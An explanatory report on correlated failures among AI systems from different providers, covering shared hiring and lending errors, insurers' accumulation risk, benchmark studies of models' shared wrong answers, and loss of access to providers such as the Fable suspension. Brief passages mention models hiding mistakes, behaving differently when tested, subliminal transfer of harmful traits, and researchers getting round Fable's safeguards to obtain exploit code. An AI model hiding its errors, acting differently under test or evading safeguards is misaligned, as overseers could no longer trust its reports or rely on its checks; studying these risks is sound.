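Human recruiters also agree with each other, sometimes because they share a prejudice, but some firms are more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one firm treats unfairly therefore has some chance of finding a fairer one. That chance shrinks if the firms all buy the same screening software. By 2021, 700 companies used hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue.

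Their experiments tested whether shared components lead to shared failures. On three fairness datasets, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenisation. The researchers were surprised to find that building systems on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. The method of adaptation mattered a great deal. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of an unchanged foundation model than when they retrained the model itself.

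Krishnan and colleagues came closer to real hiring by using applications made to eight American firms between 2014 and 2018. They identified about 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms, and adapted a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA-2 model to each firm's past decisions. The eight copies tended to wrongly reject the same people, while simpler statistical models of similar accuracy did not. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers counted a rejection as wrong only if the firm's own recruiters had called the applicant back, so any mistake by the recruiters counts as a correct answer.

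The best evidence about products on sale comes from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They took three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. For each task they compared three commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on a total of eleven test sets. All three systems were wrong together more often than independence would imply on every one of the eleven. Multiplying the error rates for three of the sets gives a sense of the gap:

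| Test set | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Toups and colleagues note that the rate at which all three systems fail is often about half the error rate of the best one. So even a customer who could try all three and tell which one was right would often avoid only about half of the best system's errors.

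Some of these shared failures may occur because certain recordings and pictures are inherently hard. Toups and colleagues reply that what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, and that they had no difficulty labelling the faces they sampled. The reason every product fails matters little to the user but a lot to a buyer, because a differently built product might cope with an unusual accent, but nothing will help with a recording that nobody can make out.

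Competition did little for the people whom every system failed. When one of the systems improved between 2020 and 2022, cases that both its rivals got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. One of Amazon's updates fixed 303 errors on WAIMAI, but none were cases that both other systems had got wrong. These products are much older and narrower than today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply to those models.

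Going back to human judgement doesn't guarantee variety either. When Toups and colleagues compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. But the models agreed with one another more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists showed no such difference.

Models trained on the same data can all exclude people who are missing from it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* considers a small group of qualified people who happen to be left out in this way. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to such a group, and four banks train their models on the same random sample of 1,000 borrowers. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes nobody from the group, and all four models might then reject its members. If each bank had its own sample of 1,000, the chance that all four samples missed the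 group would be 1.8%. The chance would be the same if the banks pooled their samples and all trained on the same 4,000 borrowers. The additional data protects the group in this example, and using models from four different providers would not help if they were all trained on the original 1,000 borrowers.

### When applicants gain from a shared ranking

Applicants as a whole are not necessarily worse off when firms share an algorithm. If two firms have one vacancy each, two people get jobs however the firms rank the applicants, so a mistake that shuts one applicant out lets another in.

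Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that candidates accept any offer, so they don't examine which job each person gets. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, give applicants preferences too. They compare stable outcomes, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes the result as mixed, because monoculture can help applicants find viable matches but makes outcomes more variable, especially for high-risk people.

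Applicants could gain from a shared ranking. Suppose many equally good people apply to the two firms, half prefer one firm and half the other, and the rankings are almost random. If the firms share a ranking, the top person can have either job and takes the one they prefer. The next person gets the other job, which they prefer half the time. On average, 75% of the people hired get their preferred job. If the firms rank separately, they will nearly always choose different people, each of whom gets one offer, so only about 50% get their preferred job.

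Both papers can be right, because Kleinberg and Raghavan count only the value of the people hired, while Peng and Garg also consider what applicants want. The same shared ranking could give firms slightly worse staff while giving those staff jobs they like better.

The argument that one person's loss is another's gain works only where places are limited. If every radiology model overlooks the same kind of tumour, no other patient benefits. Loans are in between, since a bank with a fixed sum may lend it to someone else, but a bank with spare funds may just lend less.

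### Two lenders and two providers

Using several providers can make each firm safer but still leave all firms exposed to the same flaws. Financial regulators have the same problem with investments. A bank can lower its own risk by spreading its money over many assets, but if every bank does so, they all end up with much the same portfolio and can fail together. Beale and colleagues called this the regulator's dilemma in 2011. *A risk analysis for a system stabilized by a central agent* (2015) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of many interacting institutions. In the model, sharing risk can keep each institution's own risk low while the risk to the whole system rises, and the institutions cannot observe the rise.

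Two lenders could face the same dilemma with AI. Suppose each needs a model to decide on loan applications, and two providers each sell one. In any year, each provider's model has an 8% chance of a moderate flaw, which would cost a lender £12 million in bad loans if it used that model for all its applications, and a 2% chance of a severe flaw, which would cost £30 million. Flaws in the two models occur independently. A lender that uses a model for half its applications loses half as much, and a lender that loses more than £10 million goes bankrupt.

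| Arrangement | Chance that a given lender fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the same provider | 10% | 10% |
| Each uses a different provider | 10% | 1% |
| Both split their work between the two | 4.6% | 4.6% |

When both lenders split their work between the two models, a moderate flaw in one model costs each lender £6 million, which they survive. Both go bankrupt if either model has a severe flaw, which costs each lender £15 million, or if both models have moderate flaws, which cost each lender £12 million. Splitting more than halves each lender's own risk of bankruptcy, but it makes the chance that both go bankrupt almost five times as high as when each used a different provider.

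With these numbers, a regulator should prefer separate providers only if losing both lenders at once is more than five times as bad as losing one. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) measures this harm by raising the number of failed banks to a power. If the power is 2, two failures are four times as bad as one, so splitting each lender's work between providers is still better. If it is 3, they are eight times as bad, so separate providers are better. Both arrangements are better than having everyone use one provider, which may happen if each lender buys the most popular product.

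The lenders could also have both models check every application, as a hospital might with chart summaries, and lend only when both approve. The chance that either lender fails would then be at most 1%, but if either model wrongly rejected an applicant, that person couldn't get a loan from either lender.

A monoculture can also exist within a single large bank. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers fleets of AI agents, such as hundreds of coding assistants built on one foundation model. Because the agents may fail together, each might pass its own risk check while the bank's total exposure exceeds what it can accept.

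### What insurers can tell so far

Insurers have a financial interest in whether their customers' AI systems fail together. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of making a £1 million claim, the insurer expects to pay £10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than £20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one shared flaw triggers all the claims at once, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. Insurers call the risk of many claims from one event accumulation risk. The reinsurer Swiss Re has warned that one outage or cyber incident could lead to claims from otherwise unrelated customers and under several kinds of policy, according to cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI*.

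In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of this problem, *The AI resilience challenge*. It distinguishes concentration, where organisations depend on a common provider, model or infrastructure, from correlation, where apparently separate systems fail alike because they have similar data, design or decision logic (reported in Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Correlation is harder to detect because there may be no single event to reveal it. The pattern may appear only gradually, through claims, complaints, regulators' actions and lawsuits against organisations with no obvious connection (Teleborsa, *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*).

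The study also sorts AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Existing insurance policies can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. The zone at the other extreme contains systemic risks whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance. The study suggests that especially large losses may need schemes shared with governments, like those for terrorism and natural disasters.

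The study is weak evidence about how correlated AI failures are. It rests on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Interviews can show what experienced insurers worry about and where they would look for hidden links, but not how often two providers' models make the same mistake. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* adds that Zurich commissioned the work. An insurer has some commercial interest in customers taking a new risk seriously.

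Martin Eling, also of St. Gallen, reached similar conclusions from published literature and four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his view that insurers can probably cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures affecting many organisations at once are much harder to insure. He cautions that the rapid growth in recorded incidents partly reflects more reporting and wider use of AI, so insurers can't treat it as an estimate of losses.

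Claims data don't settle the matter yet. IT-Online reports that Allianz Commercial is following AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but that confirmed claims would not put AI among its top 20 causes of loss. Insurers may also be recording some AI losses as cyber, product liability or crime claims. If a shared model misled 50 companies and their claims went into different categories, an insurer might not notice that the claims had the same cause.

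The Zurich study proposes watching insurance terms for early warnings, such as rising premiums, lower limits on cover and new exclusions. By that test, insurers did not seem very alarmed in August 2026. Cueto cites a Reuters report that QBE, MSIG, Beazley and others were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and were not adding exclusions.

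## How independent different providers' models are

The value of a second provider, as a backup or as a check, depends on how independently its model fails. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams of programmers would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that most of the programs give.

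*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each went through a million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle. Each version was extremely reliable by itself. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that two or more versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

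Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the hypothesis that the versions' failures are statistically independent. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. This removes the old objection about cost, but the failures may still not be independent, since the versions may now come from one language model or from several similar ones.

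### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison, using language models. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other Stanford University's HELM. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers were the same. Including questions that both got right would be misleading, because two good models would often agree simply by being correct.

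| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have four options, three of them wrong, while most of the Hugging Face questions have ten.

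The 60% is the share of the questions both models get wrong on which they also choose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake. It is not the share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and random, the answer is right 98% of the time when they agree. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the answer is right only 91% of the time when they agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people who oversee several AI systems may take this kind of agreement as confirmation. It is some confirmation, but weaker than it would be if the errors were independent.

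Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than the company. Their figures imply that two models of average accuracy would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if they came from different companies, and about 62% if they came from the same one. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, or roughly better than five models in six, the rate would be about 74% even across companies. A hospital that buys the best model from each of two rivals may therefore get less variety than from two mediocre models made by one company. Goel and colleagues (2025) independently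 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market, using real résumés and 20 models from five companies. The firms were all hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When the 20 firms used models chosen at random, about 20% got none. Using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a shared model would cause, but far more applicants were excluded than if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

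The results were different when each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job. By the researchers' own ratings of the applicants, firms that relied on models did worst when they all used the same one, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used the latest model from one of the five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when firms shared a model, which agrees with Peng and Garg. But sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job when firms all used one model, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. The newest models in the simulation date from 2024, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

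### When all the models are wrong

In June 2026 Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 developers were all wrong on the same question. The result matters to the many companies that now use a router, a program that sends each question to whichever model seems likeliest to answer it well. A router, a vote or any other method that picks one of the models' answers will fail on every question that all the models get wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, so such a method could score at most 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect router could gain 11.2 percentage points. Chen built four routers for a smaller group of models and an easier mix of questions, but they gained almost nothing or did harm, because a question's wording gave little indication of which model would get it right. A method that assembled a correct answer from parts of several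 wrong ones could score above 94.8%.

The earlier example of three models and four questions shows how little one can infer about routers and votes from the figures for pairs of models. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers. Model A misses questions 1 and 2, and model B misses 1 and 3.

| | If C misses 1 and 4 | If C misses 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all three miss | 1 | None |
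| Score of a perfect router | 3 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Score of a majority vote | 3 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |

Both columns have the same figures for single models and for pairs, but a majority vote scores three times as well in one column as in the other.

In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the figures for pairs of models. The gap widened as Chen added models. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The paper is a single-author preprint that no journal or conference appears to have reviewed. An earlier version put the ratio at 32 because it used the wrong kind of correlation, a mistake that Chen corrected and describes openly.

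Mislabelled questions might explain some of the 17. If the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem counts as having failed. The same happens if the marking program doesn't recognise a correct answer written in an unusual form. Chen had to replace an earlier marking program that had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, but reports no check of the answer key for these problems. Ten faulty problems among the 330 would bring the true rate down to about 2%, close to what the pairs predicted, although removing those problems would also lower the prediction somewhat.

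The shared failures on programming problems are harder to blame on faulty tests, because Chen kept only the problems for which a known correct solution passed the tests, which left 63 out of 140. All 18 models in that experiment failed the same five of these problems (7.9%).

The question format also made a large difference. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the correct answer. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, a panel of five language models judged that all 18 had failed on 10 of 79 questions. Guessing probably explains much of the change. If no model knew the answer to a four-option question, 18 models guessing at random would all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. Guessing could also hide a faulty answer key, because at least one model would probably pick the wrongly marked option by luck. Multiple-choice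 tests therefore understate how often no model knows the answer. Hospitals mostly want chart summaries and notes, which models have to write without options to guess from.

Switching to another developer reduced shared errors only slightly. Chen measured the correlation between the errors of each pair among 15 of the models. A correlation of 0 means the two models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. On a mix of fairly easy questions, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

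When the models were about equally good, a combination of three different ones scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than three attempts by the best one. When their quality differed, a majority vote among three did worse on average than the best of the three would have done alone, because the weaker two often outvoted it. The gap was 10 points on the hard questions.

### Forecasts of uncertain events

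Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts instead of exam answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events whose outcomes people already knew. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 for Claude and Gemini to 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, with an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three are in effect a "single oracle with noise". If the correlation really is 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro's own estimate is 1.3.)

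Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, since the questions go back to 2019. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so leakage of this kind doesn't explain the result. The filter would not catch outcomes that were in only one or two models' training data.

A more serious problem with the measure is that both forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome, so the errors will be correlated even if the forecasters' judgements have nothing in common. Suppose two people forecast the tosses of a fair coin, and their forecasts vary independently of each other around 50%, each with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's variation adds 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / 0.29,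 or 0.86. That is higher than any of the correlations between the three models. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but did not measure individual people's errors on these questions.

Other results in the paper are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus users' combined forecasts were also much more accurate than any model's, so the outcomes can't have been pure chance. The users did, however, have the advantage of updating their forecasts as news came in.

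### How much agreement to expect

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) objects more broadly to research on shared errors, arguing that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement researchers expect and which models they compare.

Even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each get 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones wrong. Their errors are independent within each group. Each model is wrong on 25% of the whole test, and both are wrong on about 10% of it, compared with the 6.25% we would expect if we ignored difficulty.

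Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues' random rate of one-third for HELM assumes that a model which errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. If 70% of unrelated models that err choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last, two models that both err will choose the same one 54% of the time, which isn't far below the observed 60%.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They treated each answer option as a separate item so the method could account for wrong answers that models are especially likely to choose. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but did not disappear. Nikhil Garg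 co-wrote both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues, whose findings it challenges.

The correction can also go too far, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the comparison shares a flaw, the questions it affects will look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them became indistinguishable from noise, but it reappeared as they added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. They also prove that a flexible enough description of the questions and the models can account for any pattern of agreement.

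They therefore leave open two explanations for the HELM result. The HELM models may fail independently once difficulty is accounted for, or they may have so much in common that their shared flaws look like difficulty. The Hugging Face result is clearer. Its models fall into two clusters that roughly match their developers and model families, but not their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Shared origins seem the most likely explanation.

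Of the earlier findings, this objection most weakens Kim and colleagues' comparison with random choice. Their finding that one company's models resemble each other is less affected, because it compares pairs of models on the same questions. The finding about accurate models has another possible explanation. As models improve, faulty answer keys and unusually tempting options will account for more of their remaining errors, so measured agreement would rise even if different companies' models were not converging. For example, suppose two models know every answer, but the answer key is wrong on 3% of the questions. Both models score 97% and give the same answer on every question marked wrong, so their measured agreement on errors is 100%, although neither made a mistake.

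Chen's 5.2% is a plain count, so it needs no baseline. The 17 problems may have been too hard for every model, but a router choosing among those models still couldn't have solved them.

### Why models err alike

Shared training data is the most obvious cause, since models can learn the same false claims and habits of judgement from it. Spiro's results hint at this. On technology questions that closed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of yes by 25 percentage points, almost exactly as much as the models did. Users' and models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 across topics, but there were only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions. If models inherit people's biases, a human reviewer will sometimes make the same mistake as the model.

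*Monoculture Robust Learning* shows when models that learn from the same data can still fail on different cases. Training usually involves random choices, so repeating it on the same data produces a somewhat different model. If a model gets a case wrong because of those choices, a model from another run may get it right. But more runs will not help if the data contain nothing about the case, as with the borrowers missing from the banks' sample.

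The paper proves that repetition helps if the learning method has a property called pointwise replicability. This means that if the random choices stay fixed and the method learns from a fresh sample of data, its prediction for any given case changes with probability at most ρ. Suppose a single run gets the case wrong with probability q, which must be less than one half. Then the chance that k runs on the same data all get it wrong is at most

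(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

except for unrepresentative samples, which occur with probability at most √ρ. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bound is 4% for two runs, 0.8% for three and 0.16% for four, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. It may seem odd that a method which hardly reacts to new data should produce varied models. But if the sample barely affects a prediction, mistakes must come mostly from the random choices, and each run makes those afresh.

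Replicability requires a great deal of data, and the paper concludes that giving each model its own share of the data is usually better. Its theorems are about yes-or-no classification, and large language models may not satisfy their conditions. The distinction is still useful for thinking about rival companies, whose separate training runs give some protection against accidents of training but none against gaps in the web pages they all use.

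Similar tuning may also make different providers' models more alike. Kim and colleagues cite research in which the programs a language model wrote varied less than the programs it had learned from, and models tuned with human ratings produced even less variety. This could happen across providers if raters everywhere reward the same kind of answer, but the research was about variety within single models, so it doesn't establish that tuning makes rival models alike.

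Another cause is imitation. Developers train some models on other models' answers because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. They also do it by accident, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's mistakes as well as its skills. The strangest pair in Kim and colleagues' data was Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Chance can't produce that over roughly 3,000 questions, and a customer who bought both models for variety would have got almost none. Imitation might explain the match, as might an unannounced common base, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

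A model trained on another model's output can pick up traits that the output doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. Traits generally didn't transfer when the two models started from different bases, so rival companies that each train a model from scratch are probably safe from this effect. Companies that build their products on the same openly available model have less protection.

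### From wrong answers to dangerous behaviour

A model's answer to an exam question depends mostly on what it has learned. Whether it would deceive its users or help someone make a weapon also depends on how its developer trained it to behave, what safeguards surround it and which tools it can use. Two models that miss the same medical questions might therefore differ completely in these respects, while models with different gaps in their knowledge might both learn to hide their mistakes if both companies' training rewarded answers that merely look good. Some attacks that work on one model also work on others, and Gradient Institute warns that one malicious prompt could make several systems fail at once.

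Error correlations are most useful for estimating the risk of losses that happen only if every model fails. When one model's failure is enough to cause a loss, the risk depends mainly on how likely each developer's model is to cause it. Correlations between exam errors don't measure that likelihood, since two models could give all the same wrong answers and both be harmless.

Experiments can hardly establish that two models fail independently if failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached this conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two systems never fail together in n trials, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate of joint failure is below about 3/n. Showing that two models would both do something catastrophic less than once in a million opportunities would therefore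 take about three million trials without a joint failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely, which is difficult if a model can tell that it is being tested.

Researchers could learn more about less extreme misbehaviour, such as lying to a user or getting round a safety rule, which is common enough to measure. Kim and colleagues point out that measuring correlations needs no new data, because benchmarks often ask many models the same questions. If laboratories and government testers ran the same scenarios on several companies' models and published the result for each scenario, not just each model's average, anyone could check whether the models misbehave in the same situations.

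## Losing access to a provider

A second provider helps more with lost access than with any other failure, because users notice the loss quickly and may lose very little if another provider's model can take over. Hospital staff, for example, will notice within minutes if their model stops answering, but may take months to discover that it misreads a certain kind of chart. How much a second provider helps depends on why the first one stopped. In 2026, a government order, a dispute between companies, planned model retirements and technical faults all cut users off or threatened to.

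### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against attack.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and switched both models off for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order came from the Commerce Department and was the first known use of American export controls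 against a particular frontier model on national security grounds, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic wanted its models back, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge how serious the bypass was.

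On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Users worldwide got Fable back the next day, after almost 19 days without it. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised them only that it would restore access as quickly as possible. A hospital that buys the same model through two clouds is protected if one cloud breaks down, but not if a government suspends the model.

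Neither of Anthropic's posts describes what customers did in the meantime. The easiest option was to go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available along with Anthropic's other models, so most customers probably didn't need a second provider. They had also had Fable for only three days, which gave them little time to become dependent on it. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed. National Law Review advised businesses to look for internal tools that called the suspended models and check what those tools would fall back to.

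If Mythos finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model, as Anthropic claims, the organisations that used it could not have fully replaced it with a rival. A second provider is a good backup for tasks that many models can do, such as summarising charts, but a poor one for tasks that only the best model can do.

A government order can also cut off several providers at once. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was arguing against an order it disliked, but a bank in London that uses Anthropic and OpenAI does depend on American export policy for both. An openly published model running on the bank's own computers would keep working, though it might be less capable.

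### Providers that drop customers or retire models

Cursor, an AI coding program, offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. Until the shutoff, Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models but get no new ones.

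OpenAI never shut off access. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). SpaceX had by then renamed the program Grok Build, which now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. The agreement adds protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

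Cursor's users would have been in a much better position than Fable's even if OpenAI had gone ahead. They had 11 weeks' notice, and they could have switched to Claude, Gemini or Grok without leaving the program. Constantin adds that they could have kept using OpenAI's models there by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying standard prices. But they had no say in a dispute between two other companies, and European law would not have given them much help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

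Providers also withdraw old models on a schedule. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that OpenAI will not reroute requests automatically, so any program that still calls one of these models will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day. A hospital can avoid a sudden suspension like Fable's by staying with an older model, but it will eventually have to replace that model.

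### Downtime with one provider and with two

Technical outages are usually much shorter than 19 days. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many people because they relied on Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. A change to the permissions on a Cloudflare database had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's software crashed because the file was too large, and most traffic took about three hours to return to normal. Someone with accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost access to both chatbots because of a fault at a company they had never dealt with.

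The benefit of a second provider depends heavily on how many outages have a shared cause like this. A provider that works 99.5% of the time is down for 0.5% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 44 hours. If two such providers fail independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. If a fifth of each provider's downtime instead comes from a cause that stops both, they are down together for 0.2 × 44 = 8.8 hours, plus about 8 minutes when their separate faults coincide.

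| Arrangement | Time without any provider, per year |
|---|---|
| One provider, 99.5% uptime | 44 hours |
| Two, independent | 13 minutes |
| Two, with a fifth of downtime shared | 8.9 hours |
| One provider, 99.9% uptime | 8.8 hours |

Two ordinary providers with some shared outages are therefore no more reliable than one that works 99.9% of the time. Adding a third provider with the same shared outages would cut downtime by only about another 8 minutes.

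These figures assume that the hospital switches instantly. If the 44 hours consist of 22 two-hour outages, and staff take 20 minutes to notice each one and switch, the hospital loses more than seven hours a year to the delay. A program could switch faster, but it can also fail. The delay hardly matters in a long suspension. Fable's users were without it for about 450 hours, ten times the yearly downtime in the example, and an organisation that took a whole day to change models would still have avoided most of that.

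### What a working fallback requires

Customers who contract with a second provider as a fallback need to check before an outage that their instructions work on both providers' models. If a hospital normally uses Claude to summarize charts and plans to switch to an OpenAI model during an outage, instructions that make one model list every drug may lead the other to leave some out. The hospital has to run both models on the same old charts, check the results, and repeat the test whenever either provider changes its model.

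Even switching between two models from the same company can cause problems. TecAdmin notes that GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering, and that some of the recommended replacements lack one of its values, "minimal", so programs that use that value need changing. The replacement can also be more expensive. OpenAI's suggested replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text it reads and two and a half times as much for the text it writes. At higher prices, a backup may be affordable for a morning but not for 19 days.

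The second model also needs the patient's chart. The hospital can check that the connection works by sending the backup a small share of its real work every day, but the second company then handles patient data all year. Less data leaves the hospital if the backup is used only in an emergency, but an expired password or a changed setting may stop it from working when staff need it. Practising with invented patients is a reasonable compromise, though invented charts are usually tidier than real ones, so the practice may miss some problems.

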